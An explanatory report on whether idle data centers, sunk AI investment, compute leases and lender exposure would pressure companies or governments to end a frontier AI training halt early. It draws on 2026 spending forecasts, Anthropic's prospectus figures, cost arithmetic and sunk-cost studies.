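# Would idle data centers and sunk AI investment end a halt on frontier training early?

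## The money committed to AI and the argument that it would end a halt

In a frontier training halt, companies would stop training AI models more capable than the strongest existing ones, either voluntarily or because the law required it. They could keep running the models they already have. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, publicly argued for a slower pace to give the industry more time to improve oversight and install safeguards. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX quickly expressed support, while President Trump and the Chinese government rejected the proposal, according to NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*. Others want the training of new frontier models to stop altogether.

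Both requests raise the question of whether financial losses would force a halt to end early. AI companies, cloud providers and their lenders have committed enormous sums to data centers and chips, and they have justified much of the spending by the prospect of ever stronger models. If a halt left that equipment idle, its owners would lose money every day.

### Training, inference and the companies that pay for them

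Training produces a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. Mathur, in *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027*, defines inference as running a trained model to generate responses, predictions or other outputs. A chatbot uses inference every time it answers. Inference continues after a model's training ends, for as long as people use the model.

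Reinforcement learning (RL) involves both training a model and running it. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model according to the score. This is training, and a halt would cover it wherever it pushed a model past the existing frontier. But much of the compute used in RL (the AI chips, and the data centers and power that run them) goes to running the model as it attempts the tasks. Many of the machines that do this work could serve paying customers instead.

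Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic build the models and rent much of their compute. Their largest suppliers are the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and, in many counts, Oracle. Alphabet and Meta also train frontier models. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are smaller companies that rent out AI chips and usually borrow heavily to buy them. They attract a lot of worry for their size. The bank UBS estimates that they account for about 8 percent of AI capital spending (capex, or spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips), according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*.

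The cloud companies borrow from banks, bondholders and private credit funds, which lend to businesses directly. They also buy AI chips, most of the leading ones designed by Nvidia and manufactured by TSMC in Taiwan, with memory from SK hynix and Samsung Electronics in South Korea. Chatbot subscriptions help pay all of these lenders and suppliers, so a shortfall in that revenue would affect them too.

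### Who could lift a halt

A pause by a single company is the easiest to end, because its managers can resume training whenever they choose and its board can replace managers who refuse. No single company controls an agreement among several, but any of them can leave if it accepts whatever penalty the contract contains. Once one has resumed training, the rest lose much of their reason to hold back.

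If a national law imposes the halt, companies with idle chips can lobby and sue, but they cannot lift it themselves. In the United States, repeal needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Other routes are quicker than repeal. Many laws let an agency grant exemptions or suspend a rule, and a court can strike a law down.

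Under an international agreement, governments hold the power, and any of them might withdraw. Sceptics doubt that a pause would survive the fear in Washington and Beijing of falling behind. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a group of researchers responds by proposing a "hardwired pause". Governments would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models but allow chips that run approved models quickly and are impractical for training new ones. The older chips would then go out of service. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more. Ending it late would require new chips as well as a new policy, so financial pressure would have to succeed early.

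### How much the companies are spending

Capital spending on AI roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026. The research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106 percent from 2025, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Filings from American companies show a similar pace. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reported in November 2026 that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. The latest quarter's spending exceeded the companies' cash from operations by $31.8 billion.

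*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists the 2026 spending plans that companies had disclosed by October 31: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI company xAI. The plans total as much as $828 billion, but this is not the amount a halt would strand. They are company-wide budgets that include some things unrelated to AI, and they do not separate equipment for training, which accounts for only part of the compute, from equipment for inference.

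The big US cloud companies will give their first guidance for 2027 with their results in late January, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet*. Until then, the figures for that year are outsiders' estimates. The most recent is from the rating agency Moody's. Its analyst Sean Hwang presented it on December 3, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to maintain strong earnings* (2026). The estimates differ mainly because forecasters count different buyers.

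| Forecaster | Spending counted | 2026 | 2027 | Date of forecast | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JM Financial | Four largest US cloud companies | $730 billion | $935 billion | November 27, 2026 | NDTV Profit |
| Moody's | Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave | about $800 billion | over $1 trillion | November 30, 2026; 2027 figure repeated December 3 | The Korea Times for 2027 |
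| UBS | AI capital spending in aggregate | $1 trillion | $1.4 trillion | After third-quarter 2026 results | Asianet Newsable |
| TrendForce | Nine US and Chinese companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | Undated | Telecompaper |
| Gartner | AI infrastructure worldwide, all buyers | $1.56 trillion | $2.4 trillion | Reported November 24, 2026 | Mathur |

Growth may slow after that. UBS forecasts only $1.5 trillion for 2028, and JPMorgan strategists likewise expect $1.4 trillion in 2027 before spending levels off, according to a report in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, *Moody's* (2026).

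Forecasts of cumulative spending are larger and less certain. In November 2026 the European Central Bank cited forecasts that the biggest US technology firms could spend about $5.5 trillion by 2030, according to Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*. On October 14 Gartner forecast that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, treat this gap as a cause of investors' doubts. The largest forecast, from the Brookings Institution, is $10.3 trillion of US investment between 2025 and 2032. That would be bigger relative to the economy than the building of the railroads, according to TechRadar's *AWS says 100 proposed AI data center bans will cause damage*.

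Moody's did not lower its forecast of hyperscaler spending when AI stocks fell steeply in November 2026. On November 12 it expected spending to approach $1 trillion in 2027, and on November 30 it expected more than $1 trillion, according to *Chi tiêu cho AI của các tập đoàn công nghệ lớn* on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới. But in Bank of America's November survey, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months, PYMNTS reported. Analysts build their forecasts largely from what companies have announced, so a steady forecast in November is weak evidence about what the companies will announce in January.

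### What a later decision can still change

Suppose a baker buys an oven, signs a five-year lease on a shop and sketches plans for a second shop. Then the town forbids her to develop new recipes. The price of the oven, minus its resale value, is a sunk cost, which no later decision can recover. The rent is a committed cost, which she has not yet paid but owes whether or not she bakes. The cost of the second shop is still avoidable. She can still sell the bread she already knows how to make, and whether the financial argument holds depends largely on how much of that bread people will buy.

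The $230.4 billion from the latest quarter is mostly money already spent. As for payments still owed, Moody's estimates that in mid-2026 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had about $2.8 trillion of commitments, most of which it leaves out of their roughly $770 billion of adjusted debt. About $1 trillion of the commitments is for data-center leases that have not yet begun, Báo Mới reported. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* cites a separate Financial Times count with a similar total, made up of nearly $1.5 trillion of purchase commitments at six hyperscalers and roughly $1.5 trillion of lease obligations. Much but not all of this relates to AI.

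The avoidable part is harder to measure because announced plans are unreliable. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein thought only about 35 percent of the planned US data-center pipeline was credible, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*. Some contracts also let the customer cancel if the site is late, so committed costs can become avoidable again. There may be little avoidable spending left for 2027. Moody's sees little risk of cuts that year because companies have already committed or finalized a substantial portion of the spending. A halt that began in 2027 would therefore come after many contracts had been signed, and canceling construction would save money mainly in later years.

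A rational owner ignores sunk costs, since the money is gone whether or not training resumes. Owners would still face pressure to resume, because much of their equipment could then earn something, and those that borrowed to buy it would still have to repay their loans.

### The argument in four claims

The case that money would end a halt early is a chain:

1. Much equipment would stand idle.
2. Someone would have to keep paying for it.
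3. Those losses would reach people able to lift the halt.
4. No other use would absorb the equipment.

The first claim depends on the fourth, because if other customers took over the chips within weeks, little would stand idle for long and the remaining losses would be small. The commitments above support the second claim, at least in outline.

For the third point, proponents can cite how far AI spending has spread through the US economy. Axios reported that Goldman Sachs estimates US AI investment in 2026 at about $600 billion, roughly 2 percent of GDP and a tenth of business fixed investment. By NDTV's count, the S&P 500 index of large US companies has gained nearly $33 trillion in value since late 2022, with the vast majority coming from companies whose prospects depend on AI. Losses on that scale would hurt pension savers, who would in turn put pressure on politicians.

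How difficult the third claim is to support depends on the form of the halt. When a company pauses alone, the people losing money and the people able to resume training are in the same company. Under a national law, those losing money must persuade legislators who own no data centers. Under a treaty, they must persuade governments that may have signed for reasons of national security.

Political pressure to end a halt could also build without any idle chips. Investors have paid for growth, and they might sell if models stopped improving, even if every data center were full. UBS said it would reassess its spending forecasts if ever larger investments failed to bring commensurate improvements in AI capabilities, according to Asianet Newsable. A halt could deliberately create a similar situation.

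If all four claims are true, there would be pressure to end a halt. To end it early, that pressure would also have to outweigh whatever led people to stop. This is more plausible if the halt was a precaution than if it followed a disaster.

### Scarce compute and an expensive race

One objection to the argument is that compute is scarce. The Korea Times reported that Samsung and SK hynix could not supply as much memory in 2026 as the large cloud companies wanted, and that, according to Hwang of Moody's, those companies would have invested more without the shortage. In the third quarter, Google Cloud's revenue was 103 percent higher than a year earlier, and growth at Microsoft's Azure reached 48 percent. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large US companies between May and July 2026, and none planned to cut the AI budget. Gartner attributes rising infrastructure spending partly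 to inference workloads growing faster than expected. If customers are already waiting for capacity, they would use the chips that a halt freed from training.

A stable set of models might even make inference cheaper. Researchers writing in Mint observe that manufacturers can already build a particular model into a chip, but few buyers want one while a better model is always months away. Buyers would no longer have that reason to wait during a halt.

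Then there is the cost of the race. Frontier training is an expense as well as a source of future income, and each developer bears it partly because its rivals do. Hwang described the spending decisions of the large cloud companies in these terms: they consider it riskier to invest too little than too much. A halt common to all rivals would take away much of that fear. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, points out that developers must pay for one research cycle after another while also finding the infrastructure to serve growing demand, and that a coordinated slowdown could give them financial breathing room. (Hsiao adds that no public evidence establishes this as the motive for the recent appeals.)

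The relief would be timely because four of the five companies in the survey by Quiroz-Gutierrez had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning that their capital spending exceeded the cash their operations generated. Croucher reported that Richard Saperstein, chief investment officer at Treasury Partners, thinks slower spending could free up cash at the hyperscalers and prolong the AI cycle. MacCarthy and Klaus expect slower construction to push developers toward useful applications. On this view, a halt is less risky for lenders than a continued race.

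However, cloud revenue is imperfect evidence of scarcity. It includes what developers pay to rent machines for training, so it overstates the demand that could replace training in a halt. Hwang expects attention in 2028 and 2029 to move from demand within the technology industry to what developers can earn from end customers. He does not know whether businesses will take a year or two or more than a decade to get the productivity gains that would justify paying. The savings from ending the race also depend on every serious rival stopping. A company that paused alone would save the cost of its next model, but it would still pay for the capacity it had reserved while its competitors trained their next models.

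## How much equipment would stand idle, and what idleness costs

How much equipment a halt would idle depends on how much developers use for training. The best evidence comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026, for its planned sale of shares to the public.

### How developers divide their compute

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. At most 27 percent of that, or $2.38 billion, went to serving paying customers. The rest paid for training, research, free access to the Claude chatbot and the company's own use of its models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that free access cost no more than $640 million, which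 leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent of the total, for training, research and internal use.

The 66 percent is the outlet's estimate, and Anthropic does not report such a figure. Anthropic runs its compute as one pool and does not disclose how it assigns the cost. The same chip could serve customers during the working day and run experiments at night, so accountants would have to choose how to split its cost between the two.

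Older figures roughly agree with the estimate. Epoch AI, a research group, used reports in The Information to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so training took about 60 percent of the two combined. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts Anthropic's own total for 2025 somewhat higher, at $7.33 billion. By the Tom's Hardware method, training, research and internal use took about half of compute in the first half of 2025. Their share then rose while revenue grew fourteenfold, so customer demand has not displaced research.

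Anthropic's compute expenses for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, from a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That implies compute expenses of nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, more than in the whole first half. About $5.0 billion of that quarter's compute came under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones, according to the amended filing as reported in Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. In a halt, Anthropic could let the short-term contracts lapse, and the cloud provider would then bear the cost of the idle machines.

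OpenAI has published much less. The newest usable split of its spending is for 2024, when Epoch AI estimates it spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development, with only about $500 million of that going to the final training runs that produced released models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes the experiments at various scales that come before a final run. It also finds support for final runs being a minority of the spending in what the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they went public.

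More recent figures for OpenAI give only totals. Its leaked 2025 accounts show costs of $34 billion, close to half of it paid to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, but we can't work out from those payments how much went to training. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. The 10 percent share for final runs dates from when OpenAI's compute bill was perhaps an eighth of its present size, so the share may have changed.

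No comparable split is public for Google, Meta or xAI. Google and Meta run search, advertising and recommendation systems as well as chatbots. Chip ownership is a poor guide to chip use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud partners own virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so another company's training might fill a SpaceX data center.

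Even so, a rough ceiling for the worldwide total is a third of all AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If all five used two-thirds of theirs for training, research and internal use, as Anthropic does, that would come to less than a third of the world's total. The two-thirds share is probably too high for Google and Meta, which serve billions of people. Compute outside these five goes to things like smaller developers, openly available language models and systems for biology or robotics, most of which a frontier training halt would not affect.

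### How the wording of a halt changes the idle share

A halt could cover anything from a few very large training runs to all research on new models. The table applies three versions of a halt to Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026, before any of the freed machines are put to other uses.

| What the halt forbids | Share of Anthropic's compute | Cost of that compute per day |
|---|---|---|
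| Only the largest training runs | about 7 percent | about $3 million |
| The largest runs and all frontier RL | undisclosed, between the other two rows | $3 million to $33 million |
| All research on new models | up to about 66 percent, less internal use | up to $33 million |

The first row applies OpenAI's 10 percent share for final runs to the 66 percent of Anthropic's compute that goes to training, research and internal use. This mixes figures from two companies and two years, so it gives only an order of magnitude. At the third quarter's pace, the $33 million a day in the last row would be about $70 million if the split stayed the same.

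A ban on only the largest runs might idle more than 7 percent. Experiments would stay legal, but many are meant to prepare for the next big run. A developer that expected the halt to last six months would keep experimenting to have a training recipe ready when it ended. One that expected ten years would probably cut back, leaving some of its research machines idle.

RL makes the second row hard to fill in, because during RL the chips spend much of their time running the model rather than adjusting it. A rule that forbade only adjusting the model would idle few machines, because a developer could keep generating attempts and store them for later. If the rule also forbade generating attempts for training, it would idle far more, but inspectors would have to find out what each job was for.

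Internal use of existing models could continue under any of these versions, since running a model does not make it more capable. Internal use is heavy at Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express. Engineers could go on using Claude to fix products, test security or answer support requests, but they could also use it to design training methods for the next model. A halt that covered all research would have to forbid that last use and allow the others, although they all run the same model on the same chips. Because some internal use would continue, the 66 percent overstates what even the strictest halt would idle, but Anthropic does not disclose how much compute its internal use takes.

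### What an idle gigawatt costs per day

The carrying cost of an idle site is what its owner loses per day by keeping it. People often confuse two measures of this cost. The cash cost is what the owner has to pay for interest, rent on anything it leases, minimum electricity charges, and staff. The economic cost also includes the chips' loss in value, which involves no payment.

The example below uses a site that draws 1 gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and assumes it costs $30 billion in a low case and $50 billion in a high one. In 2025 Epoch AI put the investment needed for a very large data center, a category that includes sites of more than 1 gigawatt, at $10 billion to $30 billion. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, told investors in August 2025 that a data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, of which about $35 billion would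 go to Nvidia.

The other inputs are assumptions, chosen to be simple:

- The owner borrowed the full price at 8 percent a year. For comparison, Anthropic's junior debt seemed to be trading at around 8.5 percent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi.
- It owns the land and buildings, so it pays no rent.
- Electricity costs $60 per megawatt-hour, which comes to about $525 million a year at full use, and the owner owes half of that even when the site is idle.
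- Staff, security, insurance and local taxes cost $150 million a year.
- Chips make up 70 percent of the price and lose their value evenly over five years. Anthropic's leases of chips from Broadcom also run for five years.

| Cost per day | $30 billion site | $50 billion site |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | $6.6 million | $11.0 million |
| Minimum power charges | $0.7 million | $0.7 million |
| Staff, security, insurance, taxes | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
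| Cash cost | $7.7 million | $12.1 million |
| Chips' loss of value | $11.5 million | $19.2 million |
| Economic cost | $19.2 million | $31.3 million |

Over a year the $50 billion site would cost about $4.4 billion in cash and $11.4 billion in all.

Interest makes up about 90 percent of the cash cost, so a hyperscaler that had paid for the site out of its own profits would spend only about $1 million a day to keep it idle. A neocloud that had borrowed the money would owe the full $12 million a day, plus repayments of the loan itself. If it had to pay off the chips over five years, those repayments would add $19 million a day. That is as much as the chips lose in value, so the neocloud would have to pay the economic cost in cash.

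Electricity adds less to the cost of idleness than one might expect. Even if the owner had to pay for all the power it had reserved, the charge would only double to about $1.4 million a day. Owners could realistically face such a charge, because utilities do not want other customers to pay for power lines that a data center requested and then left unused. In 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a rule requiring new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they request.

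### How many years AI chips last

The chips' loss of value is the largest item in the table and the most disputed. Companies spread the price of a chip over the number of years they expect to use it. If the chips in the $50 billion site lasted six years, they would lose $16 million of their value a day. If they lasted three, they would lose $32 million, and the total economic cost would be $44 million a day.

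The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that the big cloud companies assumed too long a useful life for equipment on a two-to-three-year product cycle. He claimed that they would therefore understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had given this view some support that March, when he joked that once the company's Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, you couldn't give the previous generation away.

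Michael Intrator, chief executive of CoreWeave, replied in November 2025 that the company's A100 chips, a 2020 design, were fully booked, and that when a contract for a batch of newer H100 chips expired, the company rented them out again at 95 percent of the original price. He has an interest in saying so, since CoreWeave depreciates its chips over six years, but rents are better evidence of how long chips stay useful than accounting policies are. Companies have also changed those policies in opposite directions. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

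Both sides could be right about different markets. An old chip can stay in use long after better ones come out if customers can't get enough new ones, as was the case when Intrator spoke. In a glut it would lose value quickly, because a newer chip does more work for the same electricity. During a halt, idle training chips would compete with old ones for customers, which would shorten the old chips' useful life. But if buyers also ordered fewer new chips, replacements would arrive more slowly and existing chips would stay useful for longer. Idle chips also wear out less. Rental prices from 2025 are therefore a weak guide to how much value a chip would lose during a halt.

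### When restarting would pay

An owner losing $31 million a day would not recover most of that money by restarting training, so its financial incentive to restart is smaller than the full loss.

Call the value of a day of training T, and the value of a day of the best use that the halt permits B. Both are what remains after paying for electricity. Let S be the money already spent on the site, and K the interest, staff and other costs that continue either way. If the owner restarts, it ends up with T − S − K. If it does not, it ends up with B − S − K. The gain from restarting is:

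(T − S − K) − (B − S − K) = T − B

The sunk cost S and the carrying cost K are the same whether or not a company breaks the halt, so neither is a reason to break it. Likewise, the baker would owe her rent even if she broke the town's rule. The chips' loss of value is no reason either, because newer chips make them obsolete whether or not they are training.

Suppose training at the $50 billion site is worth $36 million a day, and the best permitted use, perhaps renting out the chips for inference, earns $28 million a day. Restarting training would then gain $8 million a day, or about $2.9 billion a year. If there were no permitted use, restarting would gain the full $36 million a day.

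The owner has to weigh this gain against the penalties it expects and the harm it would suffer if its rivals restarted too. A 60 percent chance of a $5 billion fine has an expected cost of $3 billion, just enough to cancel the gain from a year of training in the example. If rivals are holding back only because everyone else is, a company that restarts sets off the race again and loses much of the lead it hoped for. If they are going to restart anyway, waiting doesn't prevent the race, and it lowers B because customers will leave for the rivals' better models.

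Anthropic appears to see its own position in this second way. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company will not slow down alone, and it claims that it will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement, in which its models help to build better ones. Rijo reported that it also told investors it may imminently meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A company that believes this will value training very highly while its rivals continue, but less if a halt binds them too.

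Carrying costs do matter if the owner runs out of cash. A company that cannot pay its interest may gamble on a restart, because shareholders would keep most of any gain and lenders would bear much of any loss. After a bankruptcy, the new owner would pay less for the site and owe less on it, but would still face the same choice between T and B.

Anthropic is some way from that point. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi. Even if the idle machines earned nothing, this would pay for compute for training, research and internal use at the third quarter's rate for about five years. Five years is an overestimate, because the company's payments will rise steeply as suppliers deliver the capacity it has already ordered.

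### Do people ignore money they have already spent?

The equation describes a rational owner. Psychologists have found that people often continue with a project because of what they have already put into it. If executives do the same, T − B understates the pressure to restart.

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a fictional company. Half chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, and the other half were told a predecessor had chosen. All then read that the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had failed gave that division $13.07 million on average. Those whose choice had succeeded gave it $9.18 million, and those who had inherited a failure gave it $9.43 million.

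Every student had the same $10 million sunk cost, so past spending alone cannot explain the difference. Staw attributed it to self-justification, meaning that people responsible for a bad decision put in more money to prove it was right.

Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested the effect of past spending more directly in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). In one experiment, 48 people imagined running an aircraft company that had spent 90 percent of a $10 million research budget on a plane that radar could not detect when a competitor began selling a better one. Of these, 41 (85 percent) said they would spend the last 10 percent to finish their plane. Another 60 people considered the same plane with no earlier investment, and 10 (17 percent) said they would spend $1 million on it.

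Another of their experiments used real money. Sixty people buying season tickets at a university theater were randomly assigned to pay the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. In the first half of the season, those who paid full price went to an average of 4.11 of the five plays, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 for the two discount groups. In the second half, attendance no longer differed significantly between the groups. If the same held for data centers, the pull of past spending would be strongest in the first months of a halt.

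Later results are mixed. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues ran a related scenario with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, as part of a replication project called Many Labs. Participants imagined holding a ticket to a football game on a freezing day, and those who imagined having paid for it were more likely to say they would go. The effect was real but small, about 0.3 standard deviations.

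Experiments with real stakes have often found weaker sunk-cost effects. Daniel Friedman and colleagues, in *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (2007), had people hunt for treasure in a computer game for money and found small, inconsistent effects. Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro (2010) sold a water disinfectant in Zambia at randomly varied prices and found no sign that paying more made households use it more. Scott Armstrong and colleagues (1993) tested advertising and product-design decisions for the bias Staw had reported and found little evidence of it in seven comparisons.

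None of these participants was running a company or would have broken a law or an agreement by carrying on. A study of banks comes closer to the case of a halt. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 California banks over nine years and found that banks were quicker to recognize and write off bad loans after a turnover of senior managers (1997). This fits the self-justification account, since new managers have no old decisions to defend, but a bank's troubles may also lead it both to replace its managers and to write off bad loans.

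If that account is right, who decides on a restart matters more than how much was spent. Legislators and treaty negotiators did not order the data centers, so they would have little to justify. At a company that paused alone, the decision might rest with the people who placed the orders. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the seven co-founders will control 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters, although a trust with no financial stake in the company will generally elect a majority of the board.

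## Who must keep paying: compute contracts and data-center debt

Once a company can't pay its bills, its founders and trustees lose much of their say over whether it restarts training. How soon a halt would bring a company to that point depends on how much cash it has and which payments it can stop under its contracts.

### Where a dollar of rent goes

Developers rent much of their compute under take-or-pay contracts, which require them to pay for reserved capacity whether or not they use it. Cloud providers want these terms because they must buy the chips up front and recover the price through rent. About 80 percent of the spending described in an early draft of Anthropic's prospectus was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

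Other contracts are easier to exit. Starting in 2027, Anthropic can drop its SpaceX deal on 90 days' notice, whereas its $110 billion deal with Amazon runs to 2036 (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*).

The neocloud CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers, owed lenders about 25 cents in interest for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Its revenue was $2.575 billion, according to ABC Money's *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Hit Record 1,038bp* (2026), and its interest expense was $640 million, according to the German site Aktiencheck's *CoreWeave Anleihe* (2026). CoreWeave lost $626 million that quarter because the remaining revenue did not cover electricity, buildings, staff and the chips' loss of value.

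If the developer stops paying, CoreWeave still owes the 25 cents. It can sue for the rent or look for another tenant, though a tenant is easy to find only while compute is scarce, and hard to find if every developer has spare chips. In the meantime, it has to pay the interest from its own cash. Microsoft could do that for years with little effect on its lenders. CoreWeave could not do it for long if a large customer left, so its lenders would soon be short of money too.

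Some lenders take the borrower's chips as security, so they can seize and sell them if the borrower defaults. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its chips in 2023, $7.5 billion in 2024 and $8.5 billion in March 2026, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*. Chips would be poor security in a halt, because many lenders might be selling them at once. Some lenders therefore also take a claim on the rent from long-term customers. This makes them less dependent on the chips' resale value but more dependent on a few customers. Microsoft alone provided about 67 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025.

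Lenders also write covenants into their loans, which are promises such as keeping a minimum amount of cash, limiting total debt or keeping a named customer contract in force. A borrower that breaks one is in default even if it has paid all its interest, and the lender can demand the whole loan back or charge for a waiver. Under many loans, a default on another loan also counts as a default. In a halt, a neocloud could therefore default well before it missed a payment, because an important customer had canceled.

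### Companies that exist to own chips

Anthropic leases some of its chips from special-purpose companies, each set up only to own a set of assets and owe the debt that paid for them. On October 26, 2026, Broadcom announced a $63 billion deal of this kind. A new company will borrow the money, buy networking equipment and Google-designed chips from Broadcom, and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. An earlier deal, known as Big Sky, raised $35 billion.

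The new company owes the debt and Anthropic owes only rent, so the loans do not appear as borrowing on Anthropic's balance sheet. Under accounting rules, the rent also stays off the balance sheet until a lease begins. At the end of June, Anthropic reported $6.2 billion of debt, all in notes to Amazon, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). Its leases that had not yet begun totaled $321 billion, up from about $50 billion six months earlier.

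A special-purpose company has no other business, so if Anthropic stopped paying rent, the company could pay its lenders only by selling the chips or leasing them to someone else. Broadcom has promised to make up the difference if the chips sell for less than 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026).

If Anthropic stopped paying with $40 billion outstanding and the chips sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would have to pay the lenders another $14 billion, because it has guaranteed 72.5 percent of the debt, or $29 billion. The lenders would lose the remaining $11 billion. The senior lenders, whom the company must repay first, provided about 69 percent of the money in the October deal, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). If they still held that share, they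 would be owed $27.6 billion and would get all of it back. The junior lenders would get back $1.4 billion of the $12.4 billion they were owed.

Some lenders saw this risk in the first deal. Broadcom did not guarantee $4.6 billion of the notes, and several lenders declined to buy those notes because Anthropic would not share detailed accounts, according to Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say*.

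Broadcom's maximum liability is about $43 billion in the October deal and $29 billion in the earlier one. Anthropic is the tenant in both, so a single default by Anthropic could cost Broadcom as much as $72 billion. Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that its risk would rise if it did several such deals in a short time. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, says such guarantees may make each lender safer while concentrating the risk elsewhere in the financial system.

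### What Anthropic has promised to pay

On November 10, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 30, 2027, and much of the rest extends through 2045. The version of the prospectus filed on November 2 listed a total of $895.4 billion, with about $70 billion due in the first 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*.

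Other totals were in circulation before that, and they measure different things:

- **$518 billion** comes from the confidential draft that Reuters saw in September. It covers about a decade of spending and predates several large contracts.
- **$542 billion to $567 billion** is the total that Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, took from the first public version of the prospectus. It includes $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.
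- **$807 billion** is The New York Times' tally of the contracts listed in that same version, which left the company's own total blank. Some of those agreements are conditional, so Anthropic might end up spending less, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026).

New contracts explain much of the rise. At the end of June, Anthropic had committed to about $587 billion in future leases and minimum payments, and it later signed agreements for about $245 billion more, according to Mint's *Anthropic has more cash than Nvidia and Apple combined*. The total is about $832 billion.

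Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it much less than it has committed to pay for compute. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*). At the end of June, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

### How long Anthropic's money would last

Anthropic's cash seems to have changed little between midyear and September 30, when the company had $146.6 billion, including unused bank credit. If it had drawn none of its $15 billion credit line, its own cash was about $131.6 billion.

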